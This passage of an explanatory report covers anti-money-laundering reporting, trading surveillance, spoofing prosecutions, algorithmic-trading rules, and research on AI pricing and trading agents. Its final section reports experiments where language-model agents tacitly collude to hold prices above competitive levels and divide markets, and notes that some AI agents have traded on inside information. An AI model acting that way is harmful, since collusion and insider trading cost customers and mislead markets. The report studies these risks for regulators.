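In 2020, Ronald Pol called anti-money-laundering policy possibly the world's least effective policy experiment. He estimated that governments recover less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds and that compliance costs banks and other businesses more than a hundred times the amount recovered. Europol estimated that EU member states ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. It also found that authorities investigated only about a tenth of the suspicious transaction reports they received.

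One objection to Pol's estimate is that nobody knows how much money criminals make or launder. Jensen and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that laundering equals 2.7% of world output, and Takáts cites a range of 2% to 5%, but both rest on guesses about hidden activity. This uncertainty weakens Pol's exact figure more than the argument that little is recovered. If criminals earned only a quarter of what Pol assumed, the share recovered would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. Pol's cost figure is more open to challenge because it includes work such as checking customers' identities, which banks would partly do anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

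Recovered money is the wrong measure of the reports' value, just as it would be wrong to judge a police force by whether the stolen goods it finds are worth more than its salaries. Investigators also use reports for purposes that never show up in confiscation figures, such as finding a suspect's second bank account or learning which company a fraudster used. IRS criminal investigators have said that the main suspect appeared in a Bank Secrecy Act report in about 87% of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024. That figure overstates how useful the reports are, since it includes the routine cash reports that any busy restaurant generates, and a suspect can appear in the database without the entry having helped anyone.

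The largest unknown is how much crime the reports deter. If reporting prevented even a small part of the world's fraud and drug dealing, it could be worth what banks spend on it, but neither Pol nor his critics can show whether it did. Pol, like Jensen and colleagues, complains that governments and international assessors have treated the number of reports as a sign of success. A record number in one year may reflect better detection, or it may reflect banks reporting more out of fear.

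### What customers pay

Banks bear the cost of compliance first, but they can avoid much of it by dropping customers who generate alerts. A shop that sends money abroad may bring a bank a few thousand dollars a year in fees but cost it more than that in analysts' time, even before any fine. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of most of its money transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, on which many Somali families relied. In 2015 a small Californian bank that handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia also closed the accounts of its money transfer firms, after its supervisor criticised the bank's controls. Some of the firms' customers then supported their relatives through channels with less oversight, including cash carried by hand.

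British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures released by the financial regulator. Banks close accounts for many reasons, including fraud, so these figures show the rise in closures more reliably than the number that were unjust. A customer dropped on suspicion gets no hearing, may not learn the reason, and can have trouble opening an account elsewhere. This reduces the benefit of being honest for people who look unusual to banks, such as migrants and people who work in cash.

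This complaint has recently become a political issue in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes subpoenas in which a federal prosecutor's office asked banks for the names of people whose accounts they had closed, and the reasons. Banks can therefore face scrutiny from different officials for keeping suspicious customers and for dropping them. They may then decide it is safest to file a report and keep the account open, which would lead to more defensive reports and fewer closed accounts.

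Customers also lose privacy, mostly without knowing it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have no constitutional claim to keep their bank records from the government, since they have already given the information to the bank. A suspicious activity report goes further than a bank record because it contains an accusation that the customer cannot see or correct. Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was among those wrongly reported by their banks. Secrecy is supposed to limit the damage, but in 2020 BuzzFeed News and partner newspapers published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports covering some $2 trillion in transactions. The source was a FinCEN official, who went to prison. The leak also showed that several large banks had kept moving money for customers even after reporting them repeatedly.

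### The 2026 penalties and proposals

American authorities fined several large institutions in 2026. In March FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million, then the largest such penalty for a broker. In August it fined UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, $125 million. UBS Financial Services had already paid $14.5 million in 2018. According to the law firm Troutman, the brokerage had failed to act on bad press about risky customers with ties to Russia and Latin America, which contributed to hundreds of late reports. Troutman reads the penalty as a warning that repeat offenders will pay much more. In October regulators fined American Express $350 million, less than a week before the largest case of the year.

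Bank of America admitted that it had willfully broken the Bank Secrecy Act. It had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, including more than $1 billion involving priorities such as Chinese laundering networks (Brown, 2026, *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, found that the bank's monitoring system had not properly covered trillions of dollars in transactions, and that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass suspicious activity to its investigators (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty*). The OCC ordered the bank to fix this in 2024, but more than a year later the bank had completed few of the important steps. Officials also said that the bank had put revenue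 first, limited compliance spending, and sometimes relied on the police to tell it which customers were suspicious.

FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion, of which the OCC's share was $750 million, according to ABC News' *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026). Only Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and TD Bank have paid the Treasury more. The bank says it has spent billions on technology and is close to finishing the repairs. It earned about $27 billion in 2024, so the penalty equals about 16 days' profit for several years of failures. That doesn't prove the fine was too small to change behavior, since the bank must also pay for the repairs and supervisors will be watching it closely. But the bank ignored its supervisor's order for a year, so it evidently did not expect the delay to cost much.

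The case fits the low end of Takáts's model, where the bank does not monitor properly, better than the high end, where it reports everything. A large bank can have both problems at once, because its staff may file a report on every doubtful alert while its software never looks at other transactions. Fines for failing to monitor should therefore push a bank to look at more transactions, but only fines for a single missed launderer should give it a reason to report transfers that look clean. The settlement may still produce some useless reports, because it requires the bank to go back through old transactions with an outside firm and report whatever it missed (Newsroom America, *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions Penalties*, 2026). Money that left an account years ago is hard to seize, and a bank in that position has a strong reason to report anything doubtful.

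Regulators have proposed writing a similar distinction into the rules. In April 2026, FinCEN, the OCC and two other agencies proposed new requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. Banks would put more of their effort into higher-risk customers and FinCEN's stated priorities. Supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones. The proposals were not final as of late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

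This comes close to the fine-free period that Takáts suggested. A bank that expects no penalty for one honest mistake has less reason to report a customer it doesn't really suspect, and the analysts could spend their time on something better. Such a rule would not have helped Bank of America, because a failure across trillions of dollars is systemic by any reading. Cases in between are harder. A supervisor can usually tell whether a failure was systemic only by finding many individual misses, and a bank that expects nobody to look for those may let its monitoring slip. The proposals would also leave banks paying nothing for useless reports, which is the other half of the incentive to over-report.

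## How do regulators watch trading, and what must trading algorithms disclose?

In American stock markets, brokers and exchanges must send regulators a record of every order, and the regulators look for misconduct themselves. Banks, by contrast, tell the authorities only about payments that their own analysts find suspicious. Brokers file suspicious activity reports too, but the full record doesn't depend on their judgment or on their wish to keep a customer. The drawback is that regulators hold data on millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and must search it for the few who have broken the rules.

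### How an order becomes evidence

According to SEC (2024), trading records must follow an order from its inception through routing to its cancellation, modification or execution. Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares. The broker sends the order to one exchange, which fills 200, and sends the rest to another, which fills 100 before the customer cancels. Each firm records its own part. A firm that passes an order on gives it a number, and the next firm records the same number, so a computer can link the records.

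The regulator also needs to know when two orders come from the same person. In the American system, the broker turns the customer's Social Security number into a code, and the system's operator turns that into a second code, which stays the same whichever broker the customer uses. Without this shared code, a trader could make a stock look heavily traded by selling shares through one broker and buying them through another, and neither broker would see anything unusual. Money launderers exploit a similar gap when they spread transfers over several banks, since each bank sees only its own part.

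Time stamps show who acted first only if the clocks agree. An SEC proposal of November 2026 would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, check them before the market opens and during the day, and save the logs for three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks within that limit could still differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If a trader at one firm appears to have bought 80 milliseconds before another firm received a huge order, the trader may have bought afterwards, in reaction to a price that everyone could see. The European Union holds high-frequency traders, who send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, to 100 microseconds, which is 500 times stricter.

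### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no news explained the fall. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, published their explanation on 30 September. A mutual fund company had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second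 period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Dozens of regulators took four months to work out what happened in a few hours of trading. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* reports that each exchange kept its own audit trail, and that the data did not match and was sometimes wrong or inaccessible. The SEC concluded that nobody could fully analyse the day's trading with the existing records, according to CAT LLC (2026), the company the exchanges set up to run the replacement system.

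### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The replacement is the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a single database of orders in American shares and share options. SEC (2010) argued in its proposal that the database would help exchanges detect and deter manipulation, and that illegal profits can be frozen before they disappear if the investigation is quick. The SEC adopted the database rule, Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting in 2020. The database doesn't cover futures because a different agency regulates them, even though the crash began in the futures market.

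The SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year. By 2025 the cost had passed $248 million because trading had grown so much, and cuts have brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, which had let the exchanges pass the full cost on to brokers.

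The dispute over privacy has been more bitter. The American Securities Association, a lobby group for regional brokers, argues that tracking investors without evidence of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that the association has called the database an "Orwellian registry". A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data strengthened the association's case. In January 2026 the SEC approved ending the reporting of names, addresses, birth years and Social Security numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). Regulators who find a suspicious trade can still ask the broker for the customer's name.

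The lobby group also wants to abolish the shared customer code. It argues that regulators could use the account numbers each broker assigns instead, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*. Those numbers would probably be enough to reconstruct a crash, where the sequence of orders matters more than who placed them. They would help much less in catching someone who spreads trades over several brokers, because investigators would have to suspect the person before they could connect the accounts. Tax treaties that exchanged information only on request had the same weakness.

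On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would send the SEC substantially the same data, and that Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. In an August letter, SEC chair Paul Atkins expected the change to take until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He had found that investors and market participants wanted the agency to take more responsibility for running and funding the system. Large trading firms and several exchanges backed public funding. Paying for the system from its own budget would give the SEC a reason to control costs, but the database would depend on a vote in Congress, where its critics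 also have allies.

### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The price of an E-mini contract moves in steps of a quarter of an index point, worth $12.50 per contract. Suppose a trader sells 100 contracts, then places orders to sell another 2,000 slightly above the current price. Other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices. The trader buys back the 100 contracts one step lower, earns $1,250 and cancels the orders for the other 2,000. A program can do this in seconds and repeat it all day.

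Surveillance software looks for large orders on one side of the market, followed by a small trade on the other and a quick cancellation of the large orders. Cancellation alone is weak evidence of deception, because high-frequency traders lawfully cancel most of their orders. A dealer who offers to buy and sell at the same time may also have good reason to cancel the sell orders as soon as the buy orders are filled, because the dealer's position has changed. Finding the sequence 400 times instead of once therefore shows that the trader has a habit, but not that the trader intends to deceive.

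American law defines the offense by that purpose. Since 2010 it has banned bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the trade happens, and under the CFTC's guidance recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors therefore look for evidence outside the order book. In the first criminal trial under the ban, in 2015, the trader Michael Coscia had filled about 36% of his small orders on the Chicago exchange but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer who built his software also testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

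Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the flash crash, according to the American authorities, his software kept up to $200 million of sell orders in the market, always a few steps above the best price, and changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. These orders made up at least a fifth of all sell orders. He earned about $879,000 that day. His emails gave prosecutors evidence of intent. He had asked programmers for a function that would cancel an order whenever the market came close to it, and had called his own trading spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

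The authorities said Sarao had contributed to the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues found that their data did not support blaming his spoofing, and that the large sale in an unsettled market could explain the crash. Spoofing is illegal whether or not prices collapse, so his offence did not depend on having caused the crash.

Surveillance worked poorly in this case. The exchange had records of every order Sarao placed and had written to him about his cancellations before the crash, yet he went on spoofing for years. According to Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* (2020), the lead came from an anonymous trader who noticed the pattern while replaying the day's orders at home. Prosecutors charged Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. That delay is a reason to worry about the cuts that the SEC approved in March 2026, which let the stock market database keep data for a shorter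 time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). If a stock fraud took as long to find, the evidence might already have been deleted.

In 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home confinement, in addition to the four months he had already spent in a British jail. He owed the authorities $38.6 million but had lost most of his fortune in bad investments. Large firms can pay more, and JPMorgan Chase agreed the same year to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and Treasury bonds.

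Prosecutors also tried a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a function for Sarao that kept his orders at the back of the queue, where they were least likely to trade. In 2019 the judge dismissed the conspiracy charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case. A toolmaker, such as a company that sells general-purpose trading software, is hard to convict if it doesn't share the customer's purpose. In Europe, by contrast, a firm can break the civil rules on market abuse without meaning to, because they cover orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal.

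### Laws and first prosecutions

*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) provides the best-known evidence that enforcement matters more than legislation. Of the 103 countries with stock markets that it covers, 87 had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. The cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding a country's shares, should be higher where investors expect insiders to cheat them. It did not change after a country passed a ban, but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

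A single case is unlikely to have frightened every insider in a country, so investors were probably responding to what it showed about the authorities. But governments may bring a first prosecution in the same years as they improve courts, accounting and exchanges, and the fall in the cost of equity may reflect all of these, although the researchers controlled for several. The study also measures investors' confidence rather than insider trading itself. In a later paper, Bhattacharya and Daouk argued that a good law without enforcement can be worse than no law, because honest people obey it while others take advantage of them.

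In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Corporate Finance*, Michael Aitken, Douglas Cumming and Feng Zhan compared 22 stock exchanges from 2003 to 2011. They scored how detailed each exchange's rules were and how it monitored trading, and counted suspected cases of insider trading, identified from unusual price movements before company news. Exchanges with more detailed rules and better surveillance had fewer suspected cases, but the profit per case was higher. Becker's model predicts something like this. A higher chance of detection makes small gains not worth the risk, so the people who still trade are those with the most to gain. Insiders on well-watched exchanges may also have learned to trade without disturbing prices, and the study would have missed those cases.

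### Bets on a public ledger

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, give insiders a new place to profit. Polymarket, a large prediction market, runs trades on its international site through a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. In January 2026 outsiders noticed that a new account had bet about $32,000 on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him, and had won more than $400,000. US federal prosecutors later charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on the operation. Israeli prosecutors had already charged a reservist and a civilian in February with using military secrets to bet on the same site.

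This ledger is almost the reverse of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Anyone can see the trading, so a journalist or rival trader can raise the alarm without waiting for a regulator. But the ledger shows a wallet address rather than a person, and a careful insider can split a bet across twenty wallets, much as depositors split cash to avoid a report. Investigators usually identify the person through a firm where money enters or leaves the crypto system, because that firm has to identify its customers.

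Honest traders can also look suspicious because they got lucky. Suppose 2,000 honest newcomers each bet on an event that the market gives a 7% chance, and ten insiders bet on events they know will happen. About 140 of the newcomers win, along with all ten insiders, so only one in 15 of these suspicious winners is an insider. The pattern can justify an investigation, but it isn't enough to prove guilt.

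Michael Selig, who chairs the CFTC, told a House committee in April that the agency would pursue insider trading aggressively as these markets grow, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). Operators also police their own sites. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, announced in February that it had punished one of YouTube star MrBeast's video editors for trading on contracts about the videos. At the CFTC's advisory committee in August, participants disagreed about contracts whose outcome one person or a small group can decide, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting*. Supporters valued the information such markets provide, while others pointed out that the people best placed to supply it could also cheat most easily.

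### What automated traders must disclose

In August 2012 a faulty software update caused Knight Capital, an American broker, to send millions of unintended orders, which cost it about $440 million in 45 minutes. Losses like this can happen without any intent to mislead, so rules for automated trading have to deal with accidents as well as crimes, and they require firms to provide information before anything goes wrong.

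The European Union has the most detailed rules, which have applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the exchange. It must test algorithms away from the live market, check that they work with the exchange's systems, and release them cautiously. Once a year it must stress-test its systems at twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. Staff must be able to cancel all of the firm's orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Regulators can ask how a strategy works, but firms don't have to make that public.

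European exchanges also record who or what was responsible for each order. One field identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry it out. If a bank's order causes trouble, the regulator can ask for the history of the algorithm responsible instead of interviewing the whole trading desk. The usefulness of these labels depends on how the firm defines a single algorithm. A firm that retrains a model every night has to decide whether each new version counts as the same algorithm. The rules require the firm to record material changes, but the firm first judges which changes are material.

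In February 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, issued rules on algorithmic trading by small investors, who increasingly rent algorithms or connect their own programs to a broker. It postponed the rules twice and made them fully binding from April 2026. Exchanges must approve the algorithms that brokers offer, and each automated order carries an identifier that lets the exchange switch off the algorithm behind it. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if they send more than about ten orders a second. If users can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again if the logic changes.

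Since October 2024, China has required programme traders, who use software to generate or place orders, to report their accounts, funds, strategies and software before they trade. An account that sends and cancels at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency. Its owner must also report where the servers are and how the system was tested, among other things, and may pay higher fees. Exchanges use their powers quickly. In February 2024, before these rules took effect, they barred the fund manager Lingjun from trading for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the opening.

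| | European Union | India (retail) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities can identify | The algorithm behind each order | The algorithm behind each order | The account that uses software |
| Before trading | Notice to the regulator, tests with the exchange | Approval by the exchange | Report on funds, strategy and software |
| Account of the strategy | When the regulator asks | Research report if users can't see the logic | Part of the initial report |

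I know of no study that isolates what any of these rules did to misconduct.

There is little direct evidence that these rules deter misconduct, and the case for them rests mostly on the time they save investigators. The rules cover the early steps, recording conduct and getting the records to someone who reads them, and leave the later steps to the authorities.

### The fight over source code

In November 2015 the US CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have gone further than any of these. It would have required many firms that sent automated orders straight to futures exchanges to register, to limit and test their systems, and to keep their source code available for the CFTC or the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena.

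The CFTC argued that code is a business record like any other. Inspectors could already read trading firms' books without a judge's approval, and after a crash they might need to learn within hours what a program was written to do. Code can also be evidence of intent, as it had just been in the Coscia trial.

Trading firms replied that code, unlike an order book's record of past actions, shows what a firm will do next, and that a competitor who obtained it could copy or exploit the firm's strategy. The code might not be safe on government computers either, since hackers had stolen the personnel files of millions of federal workers that year. The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which a firm can challenge. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo objected on principle, arguing that the government should not take valuable property without due process.

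In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would have required the commissioners themselves to authorise each request for code. Giancarlo voted against it and soon became chairman. In 2020 the CFTC formally withdrew the whole proposal and instead adopted three short principles that leave exchanges to make rules against disruptive electronic trading.

The opponents had the stronger argument about routine access, because a subpoena is a small obstacle in a case that takes years. Their argument was weaker for emergencies. Machine learning has since weakened both positions, because a trained model's behavior depends on numbers it acquired in training. An inspector who read the code would learn how the model was built but little about what it would do. The inspector would learn more from test results, logs of the model's decisions and the instructions it received.

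### AI agents

Regulation AT still shapes the debate. At the August 2026 meeting of the CFTC's advisory committee, one participant cited it as a cautionary example and asked the agency to ensure that a responsible person or firm can still be identified for each order, whatever kind of system sends it. Cooley reports that participants wanted the CFTC to regulate conduct rather than particular models.

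Identifying that person is harder when software acts for someone else. On 28 October the CFTC held a public forum on this problem, the first in a series that CFTC (2026) had announced in September. One session covered which requirements might apply when a software agent transacts for a market participant, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). CFTC Chair Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on Ether, a cryptocurrency, and spends them on groceries. Such a program raises the questions of whether its developer must register, who is responsible for what it does, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. Selig said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading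 Agents* (2026). He also warned that agents built on similar models might make the same trades at the same time, and that their speed could make surveillance harder.

Labels alone would not solve the problem of correlated trading. If 5,000 households use agents built on the same model and all sell in the same minute, the audit trail will show 5,000 unrelated customers, each placing a small, lawful order. A label that named the underlying model as well as the customer would expose the connection. None of the European, Indian or Chinese rules was written for this purpose, although the European field for the responsible algorithm could be adapted to it.

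Responsibility is the harder question, especially for spoofing. An operator who tells an agent only to make money has not intended to cancel any order. If the agent discovers that placing and withdrawing large orders is profitable, American prosecutors would have trouble finding anyone with the required intent, and the Thakkar case suggests that the developer would also be hard to prosecute. A European regulator could act on the misleading signal alone. Responsibility is similarly hard to assign when agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their operators.

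CFTC chair Selig has indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice, and that it is already meeting firms that want to build such tools, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. At a forum, he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for ideas, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The CFTC had not proposed a rule on AI agents by early December.

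Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission plans guidance on AI agents that sets out principles and keeps people accountable throughout the work (Srinivasan, 2026, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*). Its 2024 circular on language models already made senior managers responsible for how licensed firms use them. This approach gives the regulator somebody to punish when a licensed firm runs the agent, but it does less about a private person who runs one at home.

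Regulators are also using AI. The CFTC is building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*, and agencies elsewhere use it to monitor firms' exposures and communications, according to Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*. Banks' problem with false alarms applies here on a larger scale. A system that examined a billion sequences of orders a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would produce 1,000 false leads a day. AI may help most after a flag, by gathering a suspect's trades, reading the related messages and discarding leads with an innocent explanation. Messages matter particularly in spoofing cases, because the order book rarely proves intent. An operator's written instructions to an AI agent could be the same kind of evidence as Sarao's emails to his programmers, if the law requires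 someone to keep them.

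## What do AI systems do when they set prices or trade?

In most experiments, AI agents that set prices or trade receive little instruction except to maximize profit. They still often settle on prices well above the competitive level, and some have traded on inside information. Whether existing rules could cover this conduct depends on how it arises, how much of it happens outside simulations, and whether the law can find intent behind it.

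### High prices without an agreement

Most of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers tend to buy the cheaper one, but some prefer the other brand and some buy neither. At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller is charging the most profitable price given what the other charges, and each earns about 22 a round. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 a round on each.

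If both sellers are charging 1.92 and only one drops to 1.66, it earns about 41 that round, roughly 7 more than before. But the rival sees the cut and can retaliate by going back to 1.47. If both then stay at 1.47, the seller that cut first earns over 11 less in every later round than it did at 1.92, so undercutting is profitable only for a seller that cares little about future profits.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the exact condition. Let C be a seller's profit when both keep the price high, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, N its profit at the competitive price, and δ the value it puts on a unit of profit in the next round compared with a unit now. If retaliation is permanent, the high price holds as long as, for both sellers,

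δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

With the figures above, δ must be at least 0.39. If the rival notices a cut only with probability r, the divisor becomes D − C + r × (C − N), and the minimum δ rises to 0.72 when r is 25%. Sellers can therefore keep prices high more easily when they can readily see what their rivals charge.

Economists call this tacit collusion, because the competitors keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The high prices cost customers as much as if a cartel had set them, but competition law mostly punishes agreements. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which argues that AI agents should have to pass a test before setting prices, attributes the law's tolerance of tacit collusion to a belief that people can hardly manage it. People have many high prices to choose from and can't discuss which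 one to settle on. Software may manage it better, since it can read every rival's price and respond within seconds.

### Learning algorithms and the dispute over speed

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which simple learning programs set prices in the market just described. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. They mostly picked the price with the best estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then updated the estimate. With two sellers, the programs captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make. With three sellers they captured 64%, and with four 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds, although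 nobody had programmed them to do this.

The programs needed about 850,000 rounds to get there in the main example. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need some 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need 19 months. While learning, the program often sets prices at random, which loses money and lets rivals exploit it. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2022 that such learning was therefore unlikely to raise prices in practice. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation has to resemble the real market and rivals.

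*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptics more support, because the older algorithms it tested were slow and many of them didn't collude even when they had time. The study paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer, so competition should drive the price down almost to cost. One algorithm kept prices close to the maximum allowed when paired with a copy of itself. Of the 21 pairings without that algorithm, 20 ended near cost. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle.

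The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In the 2020 working-paper version of their study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 9% at stations that adopted it, but only if they had a competitor nearby. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase came about a year after both had adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had to learn.

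The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They also couldn't see what the software did. Even a station that changed its price 20 times a day would complete only about 7,300 rounds in a year, far too few for Q-learning that starts from scratch. The software may have been pre-trained, or its designers may have built it to follow rivals' prices. Customers paid more in either case, but if someone designed the software to follow rivals, there is a person to question about the design.

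### Language models that set prices

Language models largely remove the objection about speed, because they start with general knowledge of business and don't need to learn by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The agents couldn't send messages. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention the competitor's likely reactions.

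One version of the instructions added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Agents given this version charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, 15% above the competitive price. The other version only repeated the importance of profit, and agents given it charged higher prices, sometimes above 1.92. In February 2026 the researchers tested this second version again with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's main model, and the average price was 1.79.

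What the agents wrote about avoiding a price war was one cause of their high prices. Fish and colleagues reran earlier rounds after replacing an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the price rose by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions.

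Under the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent typically responded to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by lowering its own price by about 0.01 in the next round. This is much milder than the textbook form of retaliation, a permanent return to 1.47. However, the estimate comes from rounds in which prices had mostly settled, so it is poor evidence of how the agents would react to a drastic cut.

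Keppo and colleagues used an open reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in text before answering. Two agents told to care about future profits settled on a price of 1.80 after an average of 195 rounds, including the 100 rounds of stable prices that the researchers required. A shop that set its prices once a day would reach that point in under seven months.

They then added sellers and reported prices 36% above 1.47 with three sellers, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. But in this market, the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, calculate a competitive price of 1.37 for three sellers, and the same formula gives about 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The table uses these figures.

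| Agents | Sellers | Competitive price | Average price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told that low prices sell more (Fish and colleagues) | 2 | 1.47 | 1.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 (Fish and colleagues) | 2 | 1.47 | 1.79 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters (Keppo and colleagues) | 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Same | 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| Same | 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Same | 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% |
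| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters (*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*) | 2 | 1.47 | 1.67 | 13% |

The three agents reached exactly the monopoly price. With five, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, and the figure for five agents is the lowest price at the end. More sellers make collusion harder, as economists would expect, but in these runs even five agents didn't bring the price down to the competitive level.

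Lee and Park ran nine models in the same market with two and three sellers, for 300 rounds each. All three commercial models, including GPT-5, kept prices above the competitive level even with three sellers.

Agents have coordinated in other ways too. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models acting as firms chose quantities of several products rather than prices, and divided the products among themselves. In the auctions that Fish and colleagues ran, two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed the price up to that value. Agents told in their instructions that lower bids cost less each kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

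### How the set-up changes the price

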